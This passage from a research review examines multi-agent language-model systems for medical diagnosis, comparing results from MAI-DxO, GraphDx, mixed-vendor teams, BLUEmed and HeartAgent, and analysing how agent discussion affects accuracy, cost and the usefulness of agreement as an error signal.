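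The same problem affects the savings, some of which may come simply from telling the model that tests cost money. MAI-DxO cut o3's costs by 40% without a budget and by 69% with one, and these effects are much larger than the changes in accuracy.

Only some versions of the system had cheaper work-ups than human doctors, although The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports the saving for the system as a whole. The doctors with reference works spent an average of $4,725 per case, less than MAI-DxO on GPT-5 without a budget but about twice as much as the version that scored 80.9%.

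Memorisation probably doesn't explain the panel's lead in the preprint. The developers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished the design, and the journal published most of those after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO kept its advantage on these 56 cases. However, the totals out of 304 include the 248 cases available during development, which could slightly favour the panel over a single model with a minimal prompt.

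### What Dr. Challenger contributes

None of the published comparisons isolates the effect of Dr. Challenger. The preprint evaluates five versions of MAI-DxO: one that answers from the opening summary, one that can only ask questions, one with a budget, one without a budget, and one that combines several panels. No version removes the challenger and keeps the other four roles. The GPT-5 scores that Antipov and DoNews report are also for the whole panel.

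The evidence for the challenger role comes from Nori and colleagues' reading of individual cases in which o3 and the panel disagreed. They report that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed direction, while o3 seemed to stay with its first impression. They attribute the panel's behavior to both Dr. Challenger and the list that Dr. Hypothesis keeps.

In their main example, Dr. Hypothesis contributed more to the result. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 raised an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it,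 and a test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

DoNews retells a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease and finally attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test. DoNews presents Dr. Challenger as a key role and illustrates it with an imagined objection that nerve disease cannot explain bleeding gums. Because DoNews supplied that objection itself, the case does not show that the challenger led to the diagnosis.

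Successful examples also don't show how often changing direction led the panel away from a correct diagnosis. A net gain of ten cases could mean either that the panel corrected ten of o3's errors and lost no correct diagnoses, or that it corrected 40 and lost 30. In the second case, a challenger that intervened less might do considerably better. Counting the correct diagnoses that the panel lost would distinguish the two, as would a run without Dr. Challenger.

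### The same design on other models

A rival team got much worse results from MAI-DxO. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's own system for sequential diagnosis and compares it with MAI-DxO. The team ran both systems, along with a single agent that reasoned step by step, on three models. In their simulator, one model plays the patient, who volunteers nothing, and another supplies test results.

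They used 200 cases based on MedQA exam questions and 200 based on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, and ran every case three times. Llama-3.3 scored the diagnoses from 0 (wrong and misleading) to 10 (equivalent to the correct diagnosis), with 5 meaning wrong or incomplete but safe. The last two columns give the single agent's figure first, then MAI-DxO's.

| Cases and model | Single agent | MAI-DxO | GraphDx | Turns | Cost of tests |
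|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 7.25 | 8.05 | 9.05 | 4.7, 9.5 | $1,063, $2,460 |
| MedQA, Kimi-k2 | 7.66 | 6.92 | 9.50 | 3.6, 12.0 | $1,457, $2,221 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.3 | 7.51 | 5.38 | 9.24 | 3.8, 16.9 | $1,857, $3,029 |
| MIMIC-IV, DeepSeek-V3 | 6.60 | 5.57 | 8.27 | 5.4, 11.3 | $737, $1,497 |
| MIMIC-IV, Kimi-k2 | 6.24 | 5.19 | 8.06 | 4.0, 12.0 | $1,041, $957 |
| MIMIC-IV, Llama-3.3 | 6.14 | 3.56 | 8.55 | 4.3, 17.5 | $1,164, $1,820 |

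MAI-DxO beat the single agent in only one of the six comparisons, although its consultations were always at least twice as long. With Llama-3.3 on the exam cases, the share of diagnoses rated harmful rose from 12.5% to 42.3%. The extra questions and tests must have produced more information in many of these consultations, which suggests that the agents could not use it to improve their diagnoses.

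Tan and colleagues argue that MAI-DxO is so complex that only a model with a strong ability to follow instructions can run it. That may be right, but they did not test it, and their own scores complicate the idea that weak models are to blame. Alone, Llama-3.3 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 on the exam cases, yet MAI-DxO helped DeepSeek-V3 and badly hurt Llama-3.3. Kimi-k2 had the best score alone and also got worse. If the model's ability decides whether the panel works, it must be an ability other than diagnosis. (Llama-3.3 also did the marking, which might have favoured its own answers.)

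Tan and colleagues suggest that the complexity of real notes in the hospital records confused the agents' debate, but this is also conjecture. Their appendices do not show how many objections Dr. Challenger raised, how often an objection changed the leading diagnosis, or how uncertain the agents were.

Some consultations may also have run out of turns before the panel was sure enough to diagnose. The simulator allowed at most 20 turns, and MAI-DxO on Llama-3.3 used about 17 on average. A challenger that kept raising doubts could have used up the turns, but so could a model that repeated questions or misunderstood its roles. Transcripts would show which of these happened.

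The single agents in the two tests also had different instructions. The preprint's agent was told to ask for enough information, and o3 in that role ordered thousands of dollars' worth of tests. Tan and colleagues told theirs to be efficient, and it usually stopped after four or five turns. MAI-DxO therefore looked economical next to the preprint's agent but extravagant next to the one told to be efficient. Tan and colleagues published their prompts for GraphDx and the single agent but not for their version of MAI-DxO, so it is hard to judge how closely that version follows Microsoft's.

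### A fixed price for contradictory evidence

GraphDx handles objections with arithmetic. Before any consultation, DeepSeek-V3 lists the features of each disease in a set. The system gives a feature a weight of 4 if almost every patient with the disease has it, 1.5 if it is common, −1.5 if it is often absent, and −4 if patients almost never have it. During the consultation, the system adds the weight of each feature the patient has and subtracts 0.6 times the weight of each feature the patient lacks. The language model receives the resulting ranking and makes the final decision.

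In one published case, a 16-year-old girl had never had a period, was tall for her age and had broken bones in minor falls. The single agent diagnosed Turner syndrome, a genetic condition that typically makes people short. GraphDx connected her height and the fractures with a rare inability to make oestrogen, which was the correct diagnosis. A challenger should notice contradictions like the one between her height and Turner syndrome. GraphDx, however, takes the weight of a contradiction from a table, so a fluent argument cannot make the contradiction count for more in the ranking.

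If nobody in a consultation has mentioned an operation, the patient may not have had one, or nobody may have asked. Tan and colleagues recalculated their rankings with different settings and found that penalties of 0 to 0.3 for missing features worked slightly better than larger ones. They suggest that patients often leave out symptoms they have. A challenger that counts unmentioned features against a diagnosis would create unfounded doubt in the same way.

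The comparison with MAI-DxO is not entirely fair, because the list of diseases gave GraphDx help that the other systems lacked. Tan and colleagues acknowledged this and ran another test with DeepSeek-V3 on hospital cases whose correct diagnosis was missing from the list. GraphDx scored 7.65 and the single agent 6.66. This gain of 1.0 is smaller than the gain of 1.7 in the main test with the same model, though the two tests used different sets of cases.

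DeepSeek-V3 wrote the table, so when GraphDx runs on DeepSeek-V3, the model could already recall nearly everything in it. If writing those facts down and adding them up improves the model's diagnoses, some of its errors come from failing to use what it knows. GraphDx's approach to those errors differs from giving agents facts they never learned.

Tan and colleagues also tested parts of GraphDx separately on the exam cases with Llama-3.3, counting a score of at least 8 as a success. The single agent succeeded in 65.7% of cases. A version in which the model wrote its own summary of the evidence instead of using the table succeeded in 71.5%, the table without the arithmetic in 77.5%, and the full system in 88.3%. MAI-DxO succeeded in 50.3% with the same model and cases. Llama-3.3 could therefore benefit from some added structure, which suggests that MAI-DxO's low score came from the five-role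 discussion or from how Tan and colleagues implemented it.

### Good parts and poor teams

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that developers may not avoid such trouble by testing each role separately and choosing the best model for it. On 2,400 patient cases, a team assembled from the best components diagnosed 67.7% correctly, while a top team with a different combination reached 77.4%.

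An agent's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well the next agent can use its output. An agent may collect the right findings but pass them on in a form that the diagnosing agent misreads. A challenger that does well in a separate test of critics could have the same problem, so developers need to test it inside the team.

### Ordinary patients and real consequences

Every patient in SDBench has a disease, and many have an unusual one. In such cases the obvious diagnosis is often wrong, so a panel can improve its accuracy by doubting it. In an ordinary clinic the obvious diagnosis is right much more often, and many patients have nothing serious. By the break-even rule, the same challenger would be more likely to lower accuracy there. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose healthy people with a disease.

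The *Science* paper adds a somewhat more ordinary group of 325 patients admitted through emergency departments. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 46.8% for doctors. Neither Antipov nor DoNews reports a score for GPT-5 alone on these cases, so it is unclear from these figures whether the panel helped.

The doctors also worked under unusual conditions. In the preprint, 21 general physicians worked alone on the 56 most recent cases, without internet search. They averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. The later study allowed reference works, but its doctors were still generalists working alone, whereas a real hospital would send many of these patients to specialists. The natural comparison for a simulated team would be a team of doctors.

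In a simulation, an unnecessary test only adds to the bill. In practice, a scan may expose the patient to radiation, a biopsy can cause bleeding, and results can take days while the patient gets worse. Nori and colleagues list invasiveness, discomfort and delay among the factors their benchmark omits. These omissions make a challenger agent look better than it should, because its mistaken suspicions would often lead to further tests.

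Tan and colleagues warn that a simulated patient may be more consistent than a real one, who can be vague or misleading. MAI-DxO also read written findings rather than examining patients or interpreting images itself. According to Antipov, the *Science* study did not assess treatment or patient outcomes, and all 15 authors work for Microsoft and own shares in it.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, starting with triage in the emergency department. Patients will use the system in addition to receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its conclusions with the doctors' independent decisions. Microsoft had published no clinical results from the trial by late October 2026. Google has already run a small feasibility study of its medical system AMIE at the same hospital. DoNews reports that 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE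 in writing before an appointment, while a doctor supervised each conversation live.

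## Experiments that vary what the agents know

If agents know too little medicine to judge one another's arguments, discussion could do more harm than good. That might explain why MAI-DxO did so badly on Llama-3.3, although a model that struggles to follow five sets of instructions would also do badly. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change only what the agents know, and few experiments come close to that.

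An agent can draw on medical facts that its underlying model learned in training or that the software added to the prompt, for example after searching a textbook. Opening a prompt with "You are a lung specialist" adds no medical facts, so it can help only by leading the model to use facts it already has.

### What a specialist title adds

*Scientific Agents* (2026) tested the effect of giving a model a professional title on 400 questions from MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level medical questions. The model scored 66.8% without a title, 65.2% with one and 64.5% with a detailed professional profile. With a profile from the wrong profession, it scored 65.8%. Compared with no title, the detailed profile corrected 13 wrong answers and made 22 correct answers wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the right profile had drawn out specialist knowledge, the wrong one should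 have scored clearly lower.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles slightly raised the average rating of answers in medicine, from 4.394 to 4.457. In finance, law, science and technology, answers without a role got the best ratings. The roles made answers deeper but less clear. The suggested explanation for the benefit in medicine is that people seeking advice value caution and a professional tone, but a better tone would not help a panel of agents choose between diagnoses such as embolism and pneumonia.

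Adding a specialist to a panel can still help, because it also gives the panel another attempt at the question. On 100 MedQA questions, Riccio and colleagues' GPT-4.1-mini panel scored 46% with the Challenger and 54% when it could also recruit specialists in response. With GPT-4o-mini, however, recruiting specialists helped much less than searching did.

### Teams of different models

Putting different models in one team changes what the team knows far more than changing the agents' titles does. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet with each model alone and with teams of three copies of one model. All the doctor agents got the same generic instructions. They took turns revising a ranked list of diagnoses after reading the discussion so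 far. A supervisor agent, running on o4-mini in the main tests, commented on their lists and wrote the final one.

The experiments used about 500 cases from RareBench, a collection of rare-disease cases, and 165 difficult case reports from DiagnosisArena, all published in 2024. The table shows how often the right diagnosis came first on the list and how often it appeared at all.

| System | RareBench, first | RareBench, top ten | DiagnosisArena, first | DiagnosisArena, top five |
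|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemini alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude alone | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% | 29.7% |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Three Gemini doctors | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Three Claude doctors | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| One of each | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% | 49.1% |

The mixed team led in every column, sometimes narrowly. On RareBench, it listed the right disease among its top ten in over 20 more cases than any other system. Its lead over Gemini alone in correct first choices was fewer than ten cases, and its lead over three o4-mini doctors on DiagnosisArena was one case.

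These figures are harder to interpret because the supervisor ran on o4-mini, so even the all-Gemini and all-Claude teams of doctors combined models from two companies. On DiagnosisArena, Claude alone was right 19% of the time. Three Claude doctors with an o4-mini supervisor were right 33% of the time, about as often as o4-mini alone, so much of the improvement could have come from the supervisor's own diagnosis.

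Yuan and colleagues also tested three supervisors on MME, a group of 40 RareBench cases. A team of three o4-mini doctor agents ranked the right disease first in 15% of cases under an o4-mini supervisor and in 32.5% under a Gemini supervisor. The mixed team still had the highest accuracy under all three supervisors, leading by two, three and six cases.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers counted the cases in which only one of two systems listed the right disease. On every set of cases, the mixed team gained more correct diagnoses than it lost relative to the best single model. For MME, they report a gain of nine cases (22.5%) and no losses. This does not match their own scores for Gemini, the strongest single model on these cases. Gemini had the right disease in its top ten in 19 cases and the mixed team in 26, a net gain of seven. Nine is the gain over Claude alone. On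 the other sets, the comparison system alone was right in 7% to 14% of cases.

The models seem to know different rare diseases. On MME, the three o4-mini doctors listed the right disease in 14 cases and the three Gemini doctors in 19, but the published overlap score implies that only 7 cases were common to both groups. A team with both models therefore has more correct diagnoses to draw on, and its errors are less correlated. But the models also differ in how they reason and follow instructions, so the experiment changes more than what the agents know.

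Missing knowledge also doesn't explain why three Gemini doctors sometimes did worse than one Gemini. On the 88 cases in HMS, another part of RareBench, Gemini alone listed the right disease in its top ten in 70% of cases, while the team did so in 59%. A model must have some knowledge of a disease to name it when working alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest that identical agents reinforce one another's mistakes and move away from a correct first diagnosis.

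The mixed team could also lose a correct diagnosis that one of its members had made. In one HMS case, o4-mini correctly ranked focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a kidney disease, first. Gemini ranked it sixth and Claude left it out, because they favoured hormonal and metabolic diseases that also explained the patient's stretch marks and blood fats. In its next turn, o4-mini dropped the diagnosis as well.

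Even in the article's main example of success, the team's confidence rested partly on a finding that the agents had added themselves. The patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate, a high palate and an abnormally shaped chest. Working alone, o4-mini missed the correct diagnosis, a rare syndrome that causes gaps in the ribs, while Gemini and Claude each ranked it seventh. In the mixed discussion, Gemini introduced the syndrome, which helped the team move it to first place. But a doctor agent then began to treat rib gaps as a finding in this patient, and the supervisor cited them as the basis for a unanimous diagnosis. The patient description in the printed discussion mentions an abnormal chest but no rib gaps.

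Yuan and colleagues did not merge the three models' separate lists by formula, as Barnett and colleagues did with doctors' lists. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the models had to interact to benefit from their different knowledge.

### Decisions that defeat every model

Mixing models helps only if at least one of them can find the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, measured how often none of them can in cancer care. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and several open-weight Chinese models, on 2,005 decisions. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres. The other 419 were treatment choices in published cases of colorectal cancer. Each model answered once, without discussion or a search tool.

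The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was fully correct on 34.2% of decisions. In the best combination of three models, at least one was fully correct on 50.7%. Adding the other six models raised this by only about 7 percentage points, to 57.9%, and no model was fully correct on the remaining 845 decisions (42.1%). The figures for combinations are upper limits for any method that picks one of the models' answers, because they assume it always picks a correct answer when there is one, and a majority vote would do worse.

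The nine models failed together on 35.7% of the guideline decisions. Their individual scores ranged from 15.8% to 37.2%, so if their errors had been independent, all nine would have failed on only about 4%. Models from different companies therefore share many failures, even though adding a second and third model helped a good deal.

This means that on many decisions, no model available to act as a challenger could supply the right answer on its own. In the formula for challengers, c would be close to zero on those decisions, so overturning a wrong answer would gain almost nothing. A discussion could reach an answer that none of its members gave at first, but this never happened in Shaikh and colleagues' council of GPT-4 agents.

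Zhang and colleagues argue that models fail mainly because they cannot judge which part of a guideline applies, not because they lack medical knowledge. All nine models failed on 77% of decisions that required moving to another section of a guideline, such as the section on brain metastases when breast cancer has spread to the brain. The figure was 22% for decisions between treatment options within one section.

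The experiment does not establish that conclusion. Knowing when to move to another section of a guideline is also knowledge, and a model may have learned the treatments without learning the links between sections. Giving the models the relevant guideline pages would help show whether they lack knowledge or fail to use it. The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence. On 3% to 9% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final answer did not adopt it. Those errors are failures to use knowledge, but they account for only a small share of all errors.

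Strict marking may also have inflated the 42%. On 481 of the 845 decisions, every model got a "partial" mark, although the partial answers usually shared little with the reference answer. The colorectal cases are the weaker part of the test, because the reference answer is the treatment a doctor gave, and another treatment may have been reasonable. The guideline decisions are more reliable. Two cancer specialists checked 80 of the reference answers that no model had matched, most from the guidelines, and both judged only two to be wrong.

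### Supplying facts to a debate

If shared gaps in knowledge limit a team, a search tool should help more than another model with the same gaps. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested a debate with and without searches. The agents had to spot errors in clinical notes, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, rather than diagnose a patient. Medical experts had inserted an error into 311 of the 597 notes.

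In BLUEmed, one expert agent searches material from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and the other searches WebMD, a health website for the public. If they disagree, each answers the other's argument. A judge then decides using the arguments and passages from both sources, but its prompt does not include the note itself. The table shows results for GPT-4o without worked examples, with counts calculated from the published rates.

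| System | Accuracy | Errors found, of 311 | False alarms, of 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without searches | 55.3% | 270 | 226 |
| One agent with Mayo Clinic | 58.6% | 181 | 117 |
| One agent with WebMD | 57.8% | 193 | 134 |
| BLUEmed | 67.7% | 193 | 75 |

The debate without searches was barely more accurate than labeling every note as containing an error, which would have scored 52%. BLUEmed was 12.4 percentage points more accurate than that debate because it raised 151 fewer false alarms, although it missed 77 more errors. It found as many errors as the single agent with WebMD and raised far fewer false alarms.

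The searches may not explain all of the improvement. BLUEmed ends by applying rules that mostly change a verdict of "error" to "no error", for example when neither expert has named both a wrong term and its replacement. These rules would reduce false alarms even if the searches found nothing useful, and You and colleagues did not test them separately.

An earlier study provides the simple baseline that BLUEmed lacks. *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate* (Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz, 2025) used GPT-4o, the same two websites and 500 notes from the same collection. GPT-4o alone, with no examples or searches, scored 66.0%, close to BLUEmed's 67.7%. The prompts and samples differed, but much of BLUEmed's 12-point gain probably came from how badly its version of debate did without searches.

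Searches alone made little difference in the earlier study. A single agent with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning scored 69.7%. It scored 70.2% when it could also search WebMD and 72.6% when it could search the Mayo Clinic site instead. Two agents that each searched one site and then debated scored 78.8%. This is good evidence for combining debate with different sources, but Maiga and colleagues did not test a single agent with access to both sites. Another team of agents, built with AutoGen and without access to the two sites, scored 74.6%, which was not statistically significantly different from the best system's score.

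Accurate facts can also lead agents to a wrong answer. In one question that Riccio and colleagues describe, a patient has lost feeling in the outer forearm after heavy lifting. A search based on the question alone returned accurate facts about the radial nerve, and the agents chose the weakness that damage to that nerve would cause. When the agents reasoned before searching, the Challenger questioned the choice of nerve. A narrower search then identified the musculocutaneous nerve, and the agents chose the correct answer, weakness in bending the elbow.

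Giving every agent the same facts can make their errors more alike. With GPT-4.1-mini, Riccio and colleagues' panel scored 36.0% with searches alone and 33.9% when recruited specialists read the same evidence. The score rose to 37.0% when the specialists didn't see the evidence and their opinions went straight to the moderator. With GPT-4o-mini, the same change still produced a lower score than searches alone, so withholding evidence doesn't work for every model.

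BLUEmed also shows why swapping one model for another is a poor way to test the effect of knowledge. It tested six models with the same protocol. Without worked examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 69.2% and GPT-4o 67.7%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, scored 48.6%. But the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 59.6%, slightly below the small Qwen3-4B at 60.0%, and the larger Qwen3-8B also scored below Qwen3-4B. Differences in medical knowledge are unlikely to have produced that order.

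Formatting is a better explanation for at least some of the low scores. The software has to extract the wrong term and its replacement from each expert's reply, and if it finds no pair, it can label the note correct. Llama-3.2-3B caught only 7% of the errors. It may have known too little medicine, or it may have reported errors in a form the software could not read. You et al. say the software cannot reliably read small models' output because these models have limited ability to follow instructions.

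### Removing reviewers or the knowledge base

Removing one part of a working system at a time compares agents and facts more directly. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a team of agents that diagnoses heart disease. One agent makes the first list of diagnoses. A specialist reviewer adds, revises or deletes heart diseases, and a generalist examiner suggests diseases outside cardiology. The first agent then decides which suggestions to keep. The agents can consult textbooks, guidelines, a database written by experts, 4,000 earlier cases and the web.

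The tests below used 200 hospital notes, each with three reference diagnoses chosen by experts. The table gives HeartAgent's accuracy over its top three diagnoses, then how many percentage points that accuracy fell when the researchers removed each part of the system.

| Version | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-32B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.0% | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Without the generalist examiner | −7.0 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
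| Without the specialist reviewer | −3.1 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Without the guidelines and knowledge base | −5.5 | −6.1 | −5.1 |
| Without the earlier cases | −2.6 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Without web access | −2.4 | −1.8 | −2.2 |

Removing the generalist examiner lowered performance by 5.6 points on average, the same as removing the knowledge base. Removing the specialist reviewer lowered it by about half as much. So agents running on the same model can be as useful as an outside source of facts, at least when they broaden the search for diagnoses.

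In one published case, a woman had leaking kidneys, diabetes and heart disease. The first agent listed two of the three reference diagnoses. The generalist examiner added the third, diabetic kidney disease. The model's training had covered this common disease, but the first agent's prompt focused on the heart and had not elicited it. The specialist reviewer suggested two more heart diseases, which the first agent rejected. A challenger that only attacked the leading diagnosis might not have mentioned the kidneys.

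The loss from removing a reviewer is not fully separate from the loss from removing the knowledge base. Both reviewing agents search the outside sources, so removing either one also removes its searches, and both are weaker without the knowledge base. The generalist examiner also suits this test especially well, because experts could include diseases outside cardiology among the reference diagnoses.

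If the knowledge base mainly filled gaps in the models' training, the medically trained model, MedGemma, should have needed it least. It lost 5.1 points, only slightly less than the other models. The confidence intervals extend about 4 points either side of each score, so the experiment cannot show whether medical training makes a difference. None of MedGemma's five losses was statistically significant on its own.

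### Whether missing knowledge hurts teams more

Giving agents outside facts improved most of these systems, but it would also help a single model. To support the claim that teams fail *especially* when agents lack knowledge, an experiment would have to show that the facts help a team more than a single model. Zhou and colleagues removed HeartAgent's knowledge base and kept most of the protocol fixed, but they did not run the same comparison with one agent. Yuan and colleagues kept the protocol fixed and changed the models, which changed both knowledge and reasoning habits. The comparison of six models in BLUEmed has the same problem, along with differences in formatting.

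Riccio and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing the claim. Without searches, their GPT-4o-mini panel did worse than the single generalist, but with searches the two performed equally well, which is the pattern the claim predicts.

This is still modest evidence. The panel and the generalist used different numbers of model calls, so teamwork was not the only difference between them. Much of the panel's original deficit came from PubMedQA, and the system searched research abstracts, so it may sometimes have found the article a question was based on. But searching helped the panel on eight of the nine question sets, so PubMedQA cannot account for the whole improvement.

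In other failures, an agent had already named the correct diagnosis. In the HMS case, o4-mini began with the right kidney disease and gave it up. Almasoud's judge also passed over correct diagnoses that the debating agents had named. A search that only supplied the disease's name would not have helped in these cases, though the agents may have lacked the facts they needed to defend the diagnosis and settle the argument.

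A controlled test would use one model and give the single agent and the team the same number of calls. Researchers would run each case twice, once with a short sheet of relevant facts and once with an equally long sheet of irrelevant ones. For the woman with chest pain, the relevant sheet would include the fact that a clot can cause fever and a shadow on the X-ray, but not her diagnosis. Researchers would also record replies that the software could not read, so that formatting errors did not count as medical ones.

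Before the test, researchers could ask the model about each fact in a separate short question to learn what it already knew. If discussion does harm because the agents lack knowledge, the relevant sheet should help the team more than the single agent, mainly in cases where the model had failed the short questions. If the team still abandoned the diagnosis of embolism when every agent had the decisive fact, the cause would be how the agents respond to objections.

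## What discussion does to confidence, agreement and false statements

Discussion can change how certain a team of agents appears without changing how often it is right. Suppose two systems each diagnose 83 of 100 patients correctly, but only one flags its doubtful answers. A doctor can check those answers and find many of that system's 17 errors. Referring doubtful cases to a doctor is called deferral. The simplest form uses disagreement as the warning signal, so the system answers when its agents agree and defers when they don't.

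### Agreement before and after consultation

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether consultation damages this signal. Their protocol simplifies Tang and colleagues' 2023 design and makes nine calls to the model for each question. The first call chooses three relevant specialties. Three agents with those roles then analyse the question separately and vote. A coordinator summarises their analyses in a few sentences, and each agent reads the summary and votes again. A final call uses the three revised positions to choose the answer. The researchers recorded both sets of votes, so they could compare agreement before and after consultation within the same run.

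They used 1,272 English questions from MedQA and 2,000 from VM14K, a Vietnamese collection of multiple-choice medical questions. They measured how well agreement detects errors with AUROC, which is the percentage chance that the agents agreed less on a randomly chosen question the system got wrong than on a randomly chosen question it got right. Ties count as half, and a useless signal scores 50. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC before consultation, then after it.

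| Questions and model | Unanimous | Accuracy when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-32B | 81.2%, 96.8% | 89.9%, 84.5% | 8.2%, 15.0% | 69.2, 54.3 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3%, 96.1% | 94.0%, 92.0% | 5.4%, 7.7% | 67.8, 57.3 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8%, 83.7% | 79.9%, 70.9% | 11.2%, 24.3% | 66.9, 57.2 |
| VM14K, Qwen3-32B | 72.3%, 94.9% | 79.8%, 72.7% | 14.6%, 25.9% | 65.4, 53.6 |
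| VM14K, Llama-3.3-70B | 79.4%, 90.8% | 76.0%, 71.7% | 19.1%, 25.7% | 62.5, 55.0 |
| VM14K, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6%, 65.1% | 64.3%, 53.7% | 14.5%, 30.1% | 62.1, 56.1 |

In every row, the agents agreed more often after consultation, but their unanimous answers were less reliable. For the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer more than doubled. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because the accuracy of the final answers was always within 1.2 percentage points of that of a majority vote on the first three analyses.

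An invented example shows how discussion can increase agreement while making the level of agreement less useful for spotting errors. Three agents vote on 100 cases. They are unanimous on 70 and correct on 63 of those. The other 30 split two to one, with the majority right in 20 and the dissenter right in 10. The agents then read one another's reasoning. In the table's middle column, 80% of dissenters join the majority, whether or not they were right. In the last column, all the mistaken dissenters join the majority but none of the correct ones do.

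| | Before discussion | 80% of all dissenters switch | Only mistaken dissenters switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous cases | 70 | 94 | 90 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Split cases, referred to a doctor | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Errors among the referred cases | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| AUROC | 67 | 53 | 79 |

The majority is right in 83 of the 100 cases, both before and after the discussion. Before the discussion, the doctor reviews 30 cases and can catch 10 of the majority's 17 errors. If dissenters switch regardless of who is right, the doctor sees only 2 of the errors. If only mistaken dissenters switch, agreement also rises, but the doctor still sees the same 10 errors and no other cases.

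Nguyen and colleagues' agents behaved much more like those in the middle column. Lone dissenters joined the majority in 63 to 78% of cases when their own answer was wrong, only slightly more often than when it was right. The researchers also simulated the second votes on the split questions. When every dissenter switched at the same rate, AUROC was between 54 and 57, close to the real results. When only mistaken dissenters switched, it stayed between 61 and 68, although the agents became unanimous about as often.

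Suppose a hospital lets Qwen3-32B's team answer only the 80% of MedQA questions on which its agents agree most. The team gets 10.2% of those questions wrong if the hospital measures agreement by the agents' first votes, and 15.5% wrong if it uses their votes after consultation. The second figure is barely better than the 16.7% error rate when the team answers every question.

Even in a team of three different models, unanimity became a less reliable sign of a correct answer after consultation. On the Vietnamese questions, the team was unanimous 40% of the time before consultation, and 86% of its unanimous answers were right. After consultation it was unanimous 79% of the time, and 74% of those answers were right. Most of the new agreement came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose own accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.1%. It improved by adopting better agents' answers, so its agreement was weaker evidence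 that those answers were right.

The first votes were only a moderately good signal, and agreement among five separate answers from one model was a better one, with an AUROC of 66 to 78. The experiment also covered only one round of consultation on exam questions, in which the agents read short summaries of one another's work. But when they read the full analyses instead, AUROC still fell from 63 to 55.

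A developer can keep the better signal by saving the votes cast before the agents communicate. If the first three votes agree, the system can skip the discussion. With this rule, accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the full protocol's, and the system needed an average of 4.5 to 7 calls instead of nine.

*Within the MDT Room* (2026) reports that clinicians using a system of debating agents had difficulty telling when the agents agreed, and wanted to see this because agreement strengthened their confidence in a diagnosis. The final votes may be the wrong ones to show them, because seeing those votes would reassure them about almost every case.

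### Unanimous answers and contrary evidence

More rounds of discussion can make final agreement even less informative about whether an answer is correct. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a system in which eight copies of a small model search for evidence when they disagree and answer again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, first-round agreement had an AUROC of 68 and final agreement 51. The design makes this almost inevitable, because the system stops as soon as all eight copies agree and prompts them to answer "towards lower entropy". The number of rounds taken to agree was more informative. The error rate was 13% when the copies agreed at once and 58% when agreement took four rounds.

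Every copy can still make the same mistake from the start. The eight copies agreed immediately on 746 MedQA questions and were wrong on 100 of them. Wang and colleagues tested these answers by having the model write searches for evidence against its own conclusion. All eight copies then answered again with the retrieved documents in their prompts. Across three sets of questions, a majority of the copies abandoned 14 to 27% of the wrong answers and 3 to 6% of the right ones.

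The retrieved evidence caused nearly all of these changes. When the researchers told the copies to play devil's advocate but gave them no documents, none of the 746 majority answers changed. Irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong answers. Contrary evidence with a neutral instruction changed 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. No other agent wrote objections in this test, so a challenger that argues might have had more effect than the instruction alone.

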